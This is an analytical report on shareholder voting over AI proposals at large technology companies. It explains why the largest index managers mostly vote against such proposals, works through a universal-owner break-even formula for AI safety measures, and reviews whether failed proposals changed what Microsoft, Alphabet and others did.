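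Most other shareholders opposed the proposal too. Without the Big Three's votes, support would have been about 44%. BlackRock and Vanguard could have changed the outcome, but they didn't block a proposal that most other investors wanted. Even a majority vote would have been only advisory.

The Netflix vote comes closer to a case where the Big Three opposed the majority of other shareholders. A proposal for the company to report on its use of AI received 43% of the vote in June 2024, and all three voted against it. If their combined stake matched Goswami's figure of roughly 20% for the whole US market, they cast about 18% of the votes, and about 53% of the other votes were in favour. With the Big Three's support, the proposal would have received about 61%. Vanguard's votes alone would probably have given it a majority, and BlackRock's alone would have brought it very close to 50%. Netflix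 doesn't train frontier models, though, so this vote matters less for AI risk.

The Big Three's support would not have been enough to pass any of the later AI proposals at Microsoft or Amazon. The best-supported one, on customers' misuse of Microsoft's technology, received 26.3% of the vote in December 2025. Even if all three managers had opposed it, switching their 20% of the vote would have raised support to only about 46%. On those assumptions, about 33% of the other votes were in favour. For the proposal to pass on 8 December 2026 with all three managers' support, more than 37.5% of the other votes would have to be in favour.

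## Why do the largest index managers usually vote against, and should they?

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street say most AI proposals are badly designed or unnecessary. Some legal scholars think index managers side with boards because they gain little from opposing them, and other observers blame political and legal pressure. The voting record fits a mixture of all three explanations. Whether the managers should vote differently depends on what a safety measure would cost the AI companies, how much it would reduce the risk, and whether index managers are the right people to ask for it.

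### The managers' own explanation

BlackRock rejects shareholder proposals that it finds too prescriptive or redundant. It also considers whether a proposal addresses a risk that could affect the company's long-term financial performance. A proposal about a real danger can fail this test if the harm would fall mostly on people outside the company.

Vanguard takes a similar position. In its 2026 policies, Vanguard stresses that its stewardship teams do not dictate a company's strategy, according to Chang, an analyst at the advisory firm Georgeson. Vanguard also removed a long list of specific reasons for voting against directors, including failure to oversee material social and environmental risks.

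If the managers' explanation is right, we would expect them to support requests that fill a clear gap in a company's disclosure and to resist losing disclosure they find useful. BlackRock's votes at BP in April 2026 fit this. It opposed a shareholder request for more detail on new oil and gas projects, partly because BP already published some of it. But when BP's management asked to revoke two older climate disclosure resolutions, BlackRock abstained because it couldn't tell what BP would publish afterwards. A manager that simply deferred to the board would have voted for the revocation.

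### What a manager gains by opposing a board

*Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (Bebchuk and Hirst, 2019) argues that index managers pay for stewardship while their clients get most of the benefit. Suppose a manager holds $1 billion of a company's shares for its clients, and better stewardship would raise their value by 0.1%, or $1 million. If the manager charges 0.1% a year, it earns an extra $1,000 a year. At a discount rate of 10%, those extra fees are worth $10,000 today. So the manager has no reason to spend more than $10,000 on work worth $1 million to its clients.

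Competition doesn't solve the problem, because a rival fund that tracks the same index gets the same rise in the share price without doing any of the work.

Other scholars think Bebchuk and Hirst are too pessimistic. Kahan and Rock argue that the largest managers hold such big stakes that even low fees give them a meaningful incentive. Bebchuk and Hirst accept that the incentive can be significant, but say it is smaller than clients would want. Fisch was unsure what "underinvest" means in this debate (*Systematic Stewardship*, conference comments, 2020).

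Low fees can explain why managers put little effort into stewardship, but not why they vote against, since voting for a proposal costs no more. For that, Bebchuk and Hirst point to three costs of upsetting company executives:

- **Lost business.** Employers choose who runs their workers' retirement plans. In 2017, these plans supplied 14% of BlackRock's US client assets, 20% of Vanguard's and 17% of State Street's. A manager that favoured particular clients would be easy to catch, so Bebchuk and Hirst expect it to be lenient towards all companies instead. They cite a study by Davis and Kim, who found that fund companies with more business ties voted with management more often overall, although they seemed even-handed on individual votes.
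- **Paperwork.** An investor with more than 5% of a company can file a short form, Schedule 13G, if it isn't trying to influence control of the company. Otherwise it must file the much more demanding Schedule 13D. BlackRock and Vanguard each held more than 5% of over 2,000 companies in 2019.
- **Backlash.** When hostile takeovers threatened executives in the 1980s, most US states passed laws that protected them. Bebchuk and Hirst think fear of a similar reaction gives the Big Three an especially strong reason to be deferential.

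Vanguard is a partial exception to the argument about fees, because its funds own it and it doesn't seem to aim for a profit. Bebchuk and Hirst assume that its leaders want it to grow. If they do, it still has reason to stay on good terms with employers and politicians.

### Political and legal pressure

The backlash that Bebchuk and Hirst described in 2019 has since happened, mostly from Republican politicians who object to environmental and social investing. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. They claimed that the three had used their stakes in competing coal companies to push down coal production, and that this raised energy prices. The managers denied it. In August 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to go ahead.

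SEC staff added to the pressure on 11 February 2025 by tightening their guidance on Schedule 13G, a short disclosure form. An investor may now lose the right to use the form if it presses a company to take a specific step, such as changing its social or environmental policy, and states or implies that it will otherwise vote against the company's directors. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly paused their meetings with companies while they studied the change.

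The guidance restricts threats more than votes. A manager can still tell Alphabet what it thinks about AI safety, and nothing in the guidance suggests that it would lose the right to file the short form by supporting a shareholder proposal. The guidance most limits the managers' most powerful tool, by making it risky to tell a board privately that its directors' re-election depends on better safety testing.

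All three managers' published policies have become more cautious. Weil's *Updated for 2026 Proxy Season* (2026), a law firm's guide, reports that State Street, like BlackRock and Vanguard, removed references to board diversity and asked companies for less disclosure on sustainability. Chang reports that splitting its voting between two teams lets Vanguard express more than one view and addresses concerns about how many votes it controls. The split may also help Vanguard stay below legal limits on how much of a company one owner can hold.

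### How well the explanations fit the votes

European managers supported AI proposals far more often than US managers. Both groups voted on the same texts, so bad drafting can't explain the gap unless the two groups judge drafts by different standards. Low fees can't explain it either, because Legal & General also runs large index funds and supported 9 of the 13 proposals where the earlier table lists its vote.

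Business ties and politics are better explanations, because both probably matter more to a manager based in the United States. Rules and clients' wishes are better explanations too. Fisch notes that countries outside the United States increasingly treat stewardship as an obligation, for example through the UK Stewardship Code. The law firm Wachtell's memo *The “Big Three” Shift Approach to Stewardship* (2025) links differences between the managers' policies to the different priorities of American and European investors.

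Wachtell also describes a possible test. State Street now has one team that votes under its main policy and another that votes under a sustainability policy, and both have the same business ties. If the sustainability team supports AI proposals that the main team opposes, the reason is probably what clients asked for rather than what State Street believes about AI.

BlackRock supports governance proposals far more often than environmental and social ones, even though governance proposals threaten directors more directly. This counts against the idea that managers just defer to executives. The managers' own explanation fits the pattern better, since a governance rule such as yearly elections for all directors is clear and applies to almost any company. Political pressure also fits, because politicians mostly attacked environmental and social votes.

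The managers' deference to boards is easier to see when an activist investor tries to replace directors. Goswami reports that only one such campaign in 2025 won the support of all three managers, although they had helped activists win several prominent contests in the 2010s and early 2020s. He suggests that the managers' retreat from environmental and social issues also made them less willing to challenge boards on other matters.

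The third pattern is that support has fallen. BlackRock's counts imply that it supported 20 of 547 environmental and social proposals in the year to June 2024, 6 of 417 in the next year and 1 of 318 in the latest. Fees and business ties probably haven't changed enough to cause this.

BlackRock would say that more of the proposals had become redundant, which is possible because companies published more about these risks over the period. But the number of proposals fell by 42%, and if filers had mainly dropped their weakest ideas, support for the rest should have risen.

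Pressure could explain when support fell, but not why it was low to begin with. BlackRock opposed 10 of the first 11 AI proposals, and all 11 votes took place before the states sued or the SEC staff changed their guidance. But the campaign against environmental and social investing was already under way, and Vanguard had left a climate alliance of asset managers in December 2022.

The managers most likely vote against most proposals because their test favours boards, weak incentives give them little reason to change it, and political pressure has made them apply it more strictly. The evidence can't show how much each contributed. Other shareholders have moved in the same direction. Their median support for environmental and social proposals at US companies fell in the latest year, although it rose from 20.4% to 23.6% for governance proposals.

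### The universal-owner case for voting for safety

A universal owner is an investor so widely diversified that when one company harms the economy, the investor loses money on its other holdings. *Systematic Stewardship* (Gordon, 2022) builds a theory of voting on this idea.

Gordon separates two kinds of risk. If one company in the S&P 500 fails because of a bad product, its competitors may gain its customers, and an index fund loses little. A financial crisis hurts most companies at once, so owning more of them gives no protection. Gordon calls the second kind systematic risk and thinks index managers should concentrate on reducing it, because improving one company at a time does little for a fund that owns hundreds.

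This can mean supporting a cautious board. If an activist investor pressed a very large bank to take more risk, an index manager might side with management, because the bank's failure could damage the whole portfolio. It can also mean supporting government regulation that lowers profits in one industry.

Gordon examines the risks of climate change, financial instability and social instability. An AI disaster would belong on his list if it hurt the economy as a whole, for example through a cyberattack that shut down a country's payment systems. An index manager persuaded by his argument could publicly support mandatory testing of AI models without waiting for a shareholder to file a proposal.

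In *Externalities and the Common Owner*, Condon (2021) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing costs and benefits. In her example, BlackRock forces Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40%. Their share prices fall by 20%, and BlackRock's holdings in them lose $6.3 billion. Using a standard climate model, she estimates that the rest of its portfolio avoids $9.7 billion of damage, so BlackRock gains overall. Condon calls this an oversimplification. It doesn't fully account for how oil markets would respond, and the benefit would be smaller if other producers replaced the lost oil.

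The same calculation is less likely to show a net gain at the large AI companies because they are worth much more than the two oil companies in Condon's example. BlackRock's 8% of Microsoft was worth about $318 billion at the August 2025 share price, so a 2% fall would cost its clients $6.4 billion, about as much as a 20% fall at both oil companies.

### When would a safety measure pay?

Suppose AI companies make up a fraction *w* of a portfolio, and a safety measure lowers their value by a fraction *x*. The measure costs the portfolio *wx*. If a catastrophe would destroy a fraction *L* of the portfolio, and the measure cuts its probability by *d*, the expected benefit is *dL*. The measure pays when

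d > wx ÷ L

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the true values of *x*, *L* or *d*. If *w* is 35%, *x* is 2% and a catastrophe would destroy the whole portfolio, the measure has to cut the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points.

The six largest technology companies made up 30.8% of the S&P 500 in early November 2026, so a saver with $10,000 in the index would lose about $62 to the measure. She would break even if it reduced the chance of losing everything by 0.62 percentage points, or about one in 160. Leaving out Apple, which is less involved in training frontier models, lowers the break-even reduction to a little under 0.5 points.

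The table keeps *x* at 2% and changes the other two values.

| Portfolio | AI companies' weight | Cut needed if a catastrophe destroys everything | Cut needed if it destroys 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 companies with equal weights, six of them in AI | 1.2% | 0.02 points | 0.08 points |
| World index worth 1.5 times the S&P 500 | About 21% | 0.4 points | 1.4 points |
| S&P 500, November 2026 | 30.8% | 0.6 points | 2.1 points |
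| Hypothetical technology fund | 70% | 1.4 points | 4.7 points |
| AI companies only | 100% | 2.0 points | 6.7 points |

An investor who owns only AI companies needs about three times as large a cut in risk as an S&P 500 investor does, which quantifies the universal-owner argument. But the S&P 500 investor needs about 26 times as large a cut as she would if the index weighted all 500 companies equally. As AI companies take up more of the index, an index fund's financial interests become more like a founder's.

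The chance that a vote succeeds doesn't change the break-even point. If voting for a proposal has only a 1% chance of bringing about the measure, the expected cost and benefit both shrink to 1% of their size. A manager therefore can't justify voting against a proposal on the grounds alone that it will probably fail.

Most AI proposals ask only for a report, which costs almost nothing relative to an index investor's portfolio. An S&P 500 investor would break even on a report that cost Microsoft $1 million if it cut the chance of losing the whole portfolio by about one in 50 million. The serious financial objections to a report are that it might reveal valuable secrets, lead to costly restrictions or have no effect on the danger.

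### What the formula leaves out

Above all, the formula ignores harm to people unless it lowers share prices. If an AI-assisted attack killed a million people but reduced the value of the index by only 1% (*L* = 1%), a measure that cost AI companies 2% of their value would have to cut the probability of the attack by 62 percentage points to pay for itself. Almost nobody would accept falling short of that as a reason to reject the measure.

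The formula also leaves out savers' own lives. Suppose the catastrophe would kill the saver as well as wipe out her $10,000, and she values her life at $10 million, roughly the figure US regulators use. She should then accept the $62 loss to cut the risk by one in 160,000, a thousandth of the cut the formula requires. Gordon recognizes the general problem, warning that the people who own the funds may have interests apart from their portfolios. The formula also excludes people who own no shares.

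Some factors left out of the calculation weaken the case for safety measures. If slower AI development also reduced the value of the other companies in the S&P 500 by 0.5%, the break-even point would rise from 0.62 to 0.96 points. Slower development could also lead to deaths if it delayed new medicines.

The formula also assumes that a measure at the listed companies reduces the total danger. If Alphabet slowed down and OpenAI took its customers, an index fund would lose some of Alphabet's profits and might gain little safety. Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe to within half a percentage point, so the formula is better for seeing which assumptions matter than for deciding how to vote.

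### Objections to index managers pressing for safety

One objection is that a manager owes a duty to the investors in each fund separately. A measure that cut the risk of a total loss by one percentage point would benefit S&P 500 investors and hurt investors in the technology fund in the table. Condon notes that managers customarily vote all their funds the same way, so one group would lose. Pension funds mostly avoid this conflict because all their members draw on one pool of investments.

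Voting separately for each fund would solve much of the problem. Vanguard is partly set up to do this, since one of its two teams covers its broad index funds and the other covers US funds that track single sectors or investment styles.

Company directors have a duty to serve their own company, which makes it hard for them to defend a safety measure that helps the rest of the stock market at Meta's expense. Kahan and Rock argue that corporate law focuses on the single company. Gordon replies in *Systematic Stewardship* (2023) that law and practice have already moved beyond that focus, but admits that present institutions and politics limit what fund managers can do.

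Index managers also lack expertise in AI. BlackRock's stewardship team votes on roughly 2,500 items per person each year, which leaves little time to study how a company tests its models. But BlackRock could hire specialists, and a $10 million team would cost about one cent for every $10,000 in its index strategies. If BlackRock kept 1% of any gain, as in Bebchuk and Hirst's example, the team would pay for itself by cutting the chance of a total loss by about one in 9,000. Low fees are therefore a weaker excuse for neglecting a danger to the whole market than for neglecting a problem at one company. BlackRock would still have trouble knowing whether the team had reduced the risk.

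Some critics question whether index managers have the right to make such decisions. Savers chose them for low fees, not for their views on AI, and Condon worries about private rule-making that is accountable to nobody. This is a good reason for managers to be careful, but voting against is also a use of power. Splitting their votes in the same proportions as other shareholders would be more neutral. On the earlier estimates, the Netflix proposal on AI would then have passed, but Microsoft's 2024 training-data proposal would not.

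Antitrust law is a problem mainly for the most ambitious requests. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta compete with each other, so if the Big Three pressed all four to delay new models, a court might see an attempt to reduce output, which is close to what the states alleged about coal. Gordon argues that reducing systematic risk also protects consumers and workers, so it differs from raising prices at their expense. The economic argument may be right, but a manager who relied on it would be taking a legal risk.

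Asking each company separately for a safety report is much safer legally. But the universal-owner argument is strongest for limits that apply to all AI developers, because a company that slows down alone may lose business to the others. Supporting regulation would avoid most of this conflict, since a government can set the same limits for everyone.

Finally, shareholder campaigns need someone to lead them. Coffee, in *The Coming Shift in Shareholder Activism*, argues that diversified investors may want campaigns against systematic risk but are reluctant to run or pay for them. He thinks that activist hedge funds are poorly suited to leading them, and that whoever does lead can't charge the other investors enough for the benefit. On AI, this leaves most of the work to religious groups, small ethical investors and political campaigners.

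### What a vote against reveals

Vanguard's funds opposed every environmental and social proposal at US companies in 2025, so their votes against AI proposals that year provide almost no evidence about whether Vanguard is worried about AI.

The same is nearly true of BlackRock. Suppose worry about AI would make it ten times as likely to support an AI proposal, raising its support from the latest rate of 0.3% to 3%. It would then vote against 97% of the time if it was worried and 99.7% if it wasn't. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that BlackRock was worried should lower that to 49% after a vote against, or raise it to 91% after a vote in favour.

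A vote against a proposal is more informative when it comes from a manager that usually supports such proposals. Norges, for example, probably had a specific objection to the request for a report on Microsoft's training data when it voted against it. But even a manager that fears a loss of control over AI could oppose such a report, because the report would do nothing to prevent that loss.

What managers say to companies in private would be better evidence, but they publish little of it. BlackRock sorts its meetings with companies under five headings, such as board quality and climate, and AI isn't one of them. The foreword to its 2026 voting report does mention AI, mainly as a source of innovation and growth, and of costs that companies need to turn into profits.

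## Do failed proposals change what companies do?

Failed proposals sometimes change what companies do, but shareholder proposals have had little visible effect on AI so far. None is known to have changed how Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Apple trains or releases a model. The clearest concession came from the health insurer UnitedHealth, which agreed to publish a report on its use of AI if the filer withdrew its proposal. Alphabet's board cited the company's risk committee in opposing an AI proposal, but Alphabet had created that committee to settle a lawsuit.

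### Four ways a proposal can work

A proposal that passes puts the most pressure on a board, but none of the AI proposals at the largest technology companies has passed. A proposal that fails with high support can still serve as a warning to the board. Filers can also withdraw a proposal before the vote in return for a commitment from the company. Whatever the result, a proposal gives investors something to raise with the company in private.

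Agreements are the easiest of these effects to count. Members of the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR) filed 347 proposals on all topics in the 2025 season and withdrew 66 of them (19%) after reaching an agreement, according to ICCR's *Catalyzing Corporate Change 2025* (2025). In 2026 they filed 436 and withdrew 58 (13%) this way, according to *Catalyzing Corporate Change 2026* (2026). SEC staff no longer reviewed most exclusions in 2026, which may have given companies less reason to bargain. This may not be the main cause of the drop, because companies excluded a slightly smaller share of the members' proposals that year (22%) than the year before (24%).

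A withdrawal can also mean that the filer gave up. Gibson Dunn's *Shareholder Proposal Developments* (2025) reports that filers withdrew 19% of social proposals in 2025, up from 12% in 2024. The law firm thinks filers became more willing to withdraw after SEC staff tightened their guidance in February 2025. Some filers probably expected their proposals to be excluded and took whatever the company offered.

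SHARE asked UnitedHealth for a report on how it uses and oversees AI. The company agreed to publish one within the next quarter, covering its ethical guidelines, the limits it sets on AI and how people can complain, according to PRI's *AI Governance at UnitedHealth Group Incorporated*. That is nearly everything SHARE wanted, but UnitedHealth uses AI rather than building frontier models. Another filer withdrew a proposal at CVS Health that asked the board's audit committee to oversee cybersecurity threats from AI. PRI's *Cybersecurity Defenses for AI-Enabled Threats at CVS Health Corp* gives no reason for the withdrawal, so the proposal can't be counted as a success.

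A change at a company is good evidence of a proposal's influence if it came after the filing, resembles the request and has no better explanation. Most of the changes at the big AI companies have a better explanation, and some came before the filing.

### Alphabet's risk committee came from a lawsuit

Alphabet created its Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. The next spring, its board cited the committee as a reason to reject SHARE's proposal for the audit committee to oversee AI. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* therefore suggests that the proposal influenced the company before the vote, but the court record and the dates contradict this.

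In 2021, two public pension funds, one for Detroit's police and firefighters and one for employees of Bucks County, sued Alphabet's leaders, alleging that they had failed to stop Google from breaking antitrust law. They brought a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf and any benefit goes to the company. The two sides agreed on the main terms in April 2025, according to Scott+Scott's *Co-Lead Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025). Alphabet would set up a new board committee and spend $500 million on compliance over ten years.

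SHARE's proposal complained about changes that Alphabet made to its committees in October 2025, so SHARE must have written it after the settlement. Alphabet's lawyer told the judge that "the committee is a hundred percent this lawsuit" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Transcript of Proceedings*, 2025). He had a reason to credit the suit, because he wanted her to approve the deal. But he also called the committee a bigger fight than the money, and the 7% vote for AI oversight in 2024 is a much weaker explanation for the committee.

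The judge, Rita Lin, doubted that the lawsuit had caused the other reforms in the settlement. Alphabet had started many of them in 2021 and 2022, when regulators were already investigating it. The value of the $500 million is also uncertain, because Alphabet spent $78 million on its central compliance programme in 2024, which would come to $780 million over ten years at that rate. Its lawyer replied that the company would probably spend the $500 million much faster than the settlement required.

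Lin approved the settlement in September 2025 but gave the pension funds' lawyers $37 million instead of the $80 million they wanted (Eslinger, *Alphabet Judge OKs $500M Investor Deal But Slashes Fee Ask*, 2025). The court can still enforce the settlement's terms (Bloomberg Government, *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms*, 2025), whereas an advisory shareholder vote is not legally binding.

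The committee oversees legal and regulatory risk, so it may deal with AI mainly where AI laws apply. Alphabet's lawyer said much of the money could go towards complying with European AI rules. The settlement does not require the committee to check whether a model is safe to release.

SHARE's proposal had one small effect. In its reply, Alphabet's board said the full board oversees AI with help from the audit, risk and compensation committees. According to SHARE's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026), Alphabet hadn't disclosed this since it reorganized the committees. SHARE still wanted AI oversight written into a committee's charter, because a board can change an informal arrangement without telling anyone.

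The board's reply to the 2026 misinformation proposal was less informative. The proposal asked for an outside assessment of what more Alphabet could do. The board refused and listed what the company already did, including more than 350 exercises in 2025 in which testers tried to make its models produce harmful content (Alphabet, 2026). A public report from February had already described those exercises.

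### What Microsoft did after its votes

In December 2023, 21% of the votes cast by Microsoft's shareholders supported a proposal for a report on AI misinformation. Five months later, Microsoft published its first yearly transparency report on AI, which covered some of the same ground. But it had promised the transparency report in July 2023, when several AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House.

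The 36% vote on training data at Microsoft in December 2024 should have been the most likely to produce a response, because it passed the 30% level at which Glass Lewis expects companies to respond. Microsoft is not known to have published the report the proposal requested, and shareholders voted on a very similar request a year later. Since August 2025, EU law has required developers to publish a summary of the content used to train new general-purpose AI models. Any later disclosure by Microsoft may result more from that law than from the vote.

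Microsoft has changed most on military use, where the order of events matters:

- **May 2025.** Microsoft (2025) said its first review had found no evidence that Israel's military had used its AI or cloud services to harm people in Gaza.
- **6 August 2025.** The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft hired a law firm for a second review.
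- **25 September 2025.** Microsoft said the review supported parts of the story, and that it had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's storage and AI services.
- **December 2025.** The proposal on customers' misuse of AI received 26.3% of the vote.
- **June 2026.** Microsoft announced further changes, including stricter checks before it signs national security contracts.

The vote can't have caused the decision to disable the services, which came more than two months earlier, but it could have contributed to the changes in June. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* lists shareholders among those who raised concerns, alongside employees and the public. But according to the summary, the second review was a response to the Guardian's reporting, and the June changes grew out of the law firm's suggestions. At least one of them, a channel for employees to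 report concerns anonymously, dates from autumn 2025.

Microsoft also didn't publish an assessment of how well its human rights checks work, which the filers had asked for. Investor Advocates for Social Justice complains that the June steps have no deadlines. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use*, the review never examined the contents of the stored data. Microsoft says this was to protect its customers' privacy.

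Microsoft adds that, according to press reports, the Israeli ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud. If it did, the surveillance may have continued without Microsoft. A safety measure at a single AI developer could fail in the same way if its customers can switch to a less careful competitor.

### Apple, Meta and Amazon

Apple published more about its AI after 38% of shareholder votes in February 2024 supported a proposal for a report on its use of the technology. The timing and subject are consistent with a response to the vote, but Apple also launched Apple Intelligence that year, and companies usually publish technical details when they launch a major product. The vote may have affected how much Apple published, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

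In May 2024, a majority of Meta's independent shareholders voted for a report on AI-generated misinformation, but in January 2025 the company announced the end of its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States. The programme dealt with all kinds of false posts, not just those made with AI, so ending it wasn't a direct response to the proposal. Still, the decision suggests that the vote had little influence on Meta's founder, who controls the company.

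Alphabet also loosened an AI policy after a failed proposal drew strong support. In June 2024, nearly half of the votes cast by independent shareholders backed a human rights assessment of the company's AI-driven advertising. In early 2025, Google dropped a public commitment not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

Open MIC's *Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2023) reports that neither Amazon nor Alphabet contacted the filers to discuss any of the proposals Open MIC supported that year. Open MIC campaigns for such proposals, so this is one side's account. Without talks, filers can't reach a withdrawal agreement and are left with a public vote. Alphabet's founders can vote a proposal down, and no AI proposal at Amazon has come close to passing.

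### Research on passed and failed proposals

Boards often ignore even proposals that pass. Ertimur, Ferri and Stubben (2010), in *Board of Directors' Responsiveness to Shareholders*, studied governance proposals that won a majority between 1997 and 2004. Boards became much more responsive after 2002 but carried out only around 40% of these proposals. They were more likely to act when support was higher, and directors who acted were less likely to lose their seats.

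Other researchers compare proposals that barely pass with ones that barely fail. A company where a proposal gets 50.5% should be much like one where it gets 49.5%, so a later difference between them is probably due to the result. Cuñat, Gine and Guadalupe (2012), in *The Vote Is Cast*, used this method on governance proposals and found that share prices rose about 1.3% more on the day when a proposal narrowly passed. Allowing for boards that don't act on a passed proposal, they estimated that adopting one raises a company's value by 2.8%. Flammer (2015) found a smaller gain of about 1.8% for proposals on social responsibility.

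In *How Close Are Close Shareholder Votes?*, Bach and Metzger (2019) question the method. Between 2003 and 2016, management won far more of the closest votes than it would have by chance, which suggests that some companies can influence a close result. If so, companies where a proposal narrowly passed may differ in other ways from those where one narrowly failed.

These studies are not very encouraging for AI proposals, most of which fall far short of a majority. If a narrow win has a larger effect than a narrow loss, boards respond to whether a proposal passes, not just to how much support it gets. The studies also measure share prices, and a safety measure could protect the public while lowering a company's share price.

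Grewal, Serafeim and Yoon (2016) looked more directly at failed proposals. Their working paper, *Shareholder Activism on Sustainability Issues*, covers 2,665 proposals on environmental, social and governance issues. After receiving a proposal, companies improved on the issue it raised, even though the proposals almost never won a majority. But filers often choose companies already under pressure from journalists or regulators, as Microsoft was over Gaza, so some of the improvement might have happened without a proposal.

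Such a study would also be hard to repeat for AI safety, because outsiders have no agreed measure of how safe a company's models are. If a proposal led a developer to publish a longer safety report, a rating based on disclosure would go up even if the models were no safer.

### Private talks with index managers

Private engagement can work, though most attempts fail. *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) studied one large asset manager's records of 2,152 engagements with US companies between 1999 and 2009, of which about 18% succeeded. That manager had chosen to specialize in engagement, so the success rate could easily be lower for an index manager covering thousands of companies.

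*The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World*, by Azar, Duro and colleagues (2021), found that the Big Three fund managers engaged most often with large, high-emission companies in which they held big stakes. Companies in which they owned more shares tended to reduce their emissions afterwards, and this pattern became stronger over time.

The study doesn't prove that the managers caused the reductions, because companies with more index investors may differ in other ways. Its data also end in 2018, before political pressure made the managers more cautious. Managers can compare carbon emissions between companies and from year to year, but they can't yet do the same for the risk of losing control of an AI system.

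A campaign for more women on boards is better evidence that index managers can change companies when they want to. In 2017 the Big Three called for more female directors, and State Street began voting against directors at companies with all-male boards. *The Big Three and Board Gender Diversity* (Gormley, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the campaign led companies to add at least 2.5 times as many female directors in 2019 as in 2016.

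Companies could easily meet that request, and anyone could check whether they had. The managers could make an equally simple request about AI, such as that every large developer name the directors responsible for model safety. The SEC staff's 2025 guidance makes it riskier for managers to attach an explicit threat to vote against directors. At Meta and Alphabet, the founders could keep the directors in place anyway.

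### Engine No. 1 at ExxonMobil

In May 2021 Engine No. 1, a small investment firm that owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, won three of the 12 seats on the company's board. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street each supported at least two of the firm's candidates, and without their votes the firm would almost certainly have lost.

Engine No. 1 argued that ExxonMobil had no credible plan for a world that used less oil. It also had a strong financial case, because ExxonMobil had lost more than $22 billion in 2020 and its shares had done badly for years. So an index manager could support Engine No. 1 without putting the climate ahead of its clients' returns.

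The new directors did not turn ExxonMobil away from oil. In early 2022 the company said it aimed to cut the net emissions from its own operations to zero by 2050, but that target excludes emissions from the fuel its customers burn. In 2023 it agreed to buy Pioneer, a large shale oil producer, for about $60 billion. It has also strengthened its position against future campaigns. In 2025 SEC staff let ExxonMobil offer small shareholders a system that automatically casts their votes with the board, according to SquareWell's *What Do Shareholders Propose* (2026).

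A similar campaign is legally possible at Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia. An outside challenger would have to nominate directors, since BlackRock, for example, doesn't nominate any. The challenger would also need a financial argument, which is hard to make while AI is raising these companies' profits. A serious accident with a model could make that argument easier, but the campaign would then come after the harm. At Alphabet and Meta, a challenger would need the founders' votes.

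### Other tools

Index funds and their clients have other ways to influence a company, but some are open only to the clients.

| Tool | What an index fund can do | What only its clients can do |
|---|---|---|
| Votes against directors | Oppose the directors responsible for AI | Choose another voting policy, where the manager offers one |
| Selling shares | Sell only when its index changes | Move to a fund that leaves out AI companies |
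| Changing managers | Nothing | Give the money to a manager with a different voting record |
| Lawsuits | Sue over the shares it holds | Sue over shares they own directly |

**Votes against directors.** Shareholders have rarely voted against directors to protest about AI. In June 2026, Roger Ferguson chaired both Alphabet's audit committee and its new risk committee. Leaving out Class B shares, about 11.5% of the votes supported SHARE's proposal that the audit committee oversee AI, but under 5% opposed Ferguson or abstained, so most of the proposal's supporters evidently didn't blame him.

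An Alphabet director who failed to win a majority would have to offer to resign, but a board committee would consider the offer, so even a successful protest vote wouldn't automatically remove the director. At Microsoft, a much smaller protest vote could embarrass a director enough to get a response, especially if an index fund manager explained its vote.

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares selling shares with voting them. Suppose a safety measure would cost a company $1 billion and spare the public $2 billion of harm. A shareholder who owns a ten-millionth of the company would lose $100 if it adopted the measure. She will vote for it if sparing other people that harm is worth more than $100 to her.

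If she sells her shares instead, someone who doesn't mind the harm can buy them at a slightly lower price. The company has a financial reason to adopt the measure only if enough people sell that the lower share price costs it more than the measure would. Broccardo and colleagues conclude that when most investors care about others at least a little, voting gives the best result for society and selling doesn't. When most investors are purely selfish, selling works better than voting but still generally falls short of the best result.

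The model assumes that companies do what a majority of shareholders want. In practice, AI proposals don't bind the board, founders can outvote everyone else at two of the largest companies, and most savers never vote. The result therefore supports giving shareholders more say, but it doesn't show that voting on AI works under current rules.

Selling shares also has problems as a way to influence a company as rich as Alphabet. Its operations brought in $164.7 billion of cash in 2025, far more than the $91.4 billion it spent on buildings and equipment, and it spent $45.7 billion buying back its own shares. A lower share price would have hurt employees, who receive much of their pay in stock, more than it would have limited AI spending. But Alphabet offered new shares in 2026, so it may now depend more on investors.

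A large pension fund can dismiss an asset manager. In early 2025 the People's Pension in Britain moved £28 billion away from State Street, mostly to Amundi, citing responsible investment as a reason. Amundi had been far more willing than State Street to support AI proposals. No large client is known to have changed managers specifically because of AI.

Clients also push in the opposite direction. In March 2024, a Texas school fund withdrew $8.5 billion from BlackRock because of BlackRock's environmental policies. That is only about a thousandth of the value of the shares BlackRock held for clients in June 2026, but the threat that others may follow matters more than the fees from one account.

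A pension fund that owns shares directly can also file proposals. PFA Pension and Parnassus Investments joined SHARE in filing the 2026 proposal at Alphabet, according to SHARE (2026).

Founders can't defeat a lawsuit with their votes. In the antitrust suit, the pension funds accused Larry Page and Sergey Brin, among other officials (Insurance Journal, 2025). Alphabet had also settled shareholder lawsuits over sexual misconduct in 2020, committing $310 million (Fortune, 2020). An index fund could bring such a case too, but Bebchuk and Hirst found that the Big Three had avoided leading shareholder lawsuits.

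Suing is slow. The antitrust case took nearly five years, even though the pension funds could use more than a million pages that Google had already given to the Texas attorney general. Shareholders also need evidence that directors broke their legal duties. The funds argued that Alphabet's board had ignored warnings about illegal conduct. A board that knowingly approved a dangerous but legal model would be much harder to sue, because courts usually leave lawful business risks to directors. Laws requiring safety testing would make lawsuits more useful, since shareholders could then accuse a board of ignoring violations.
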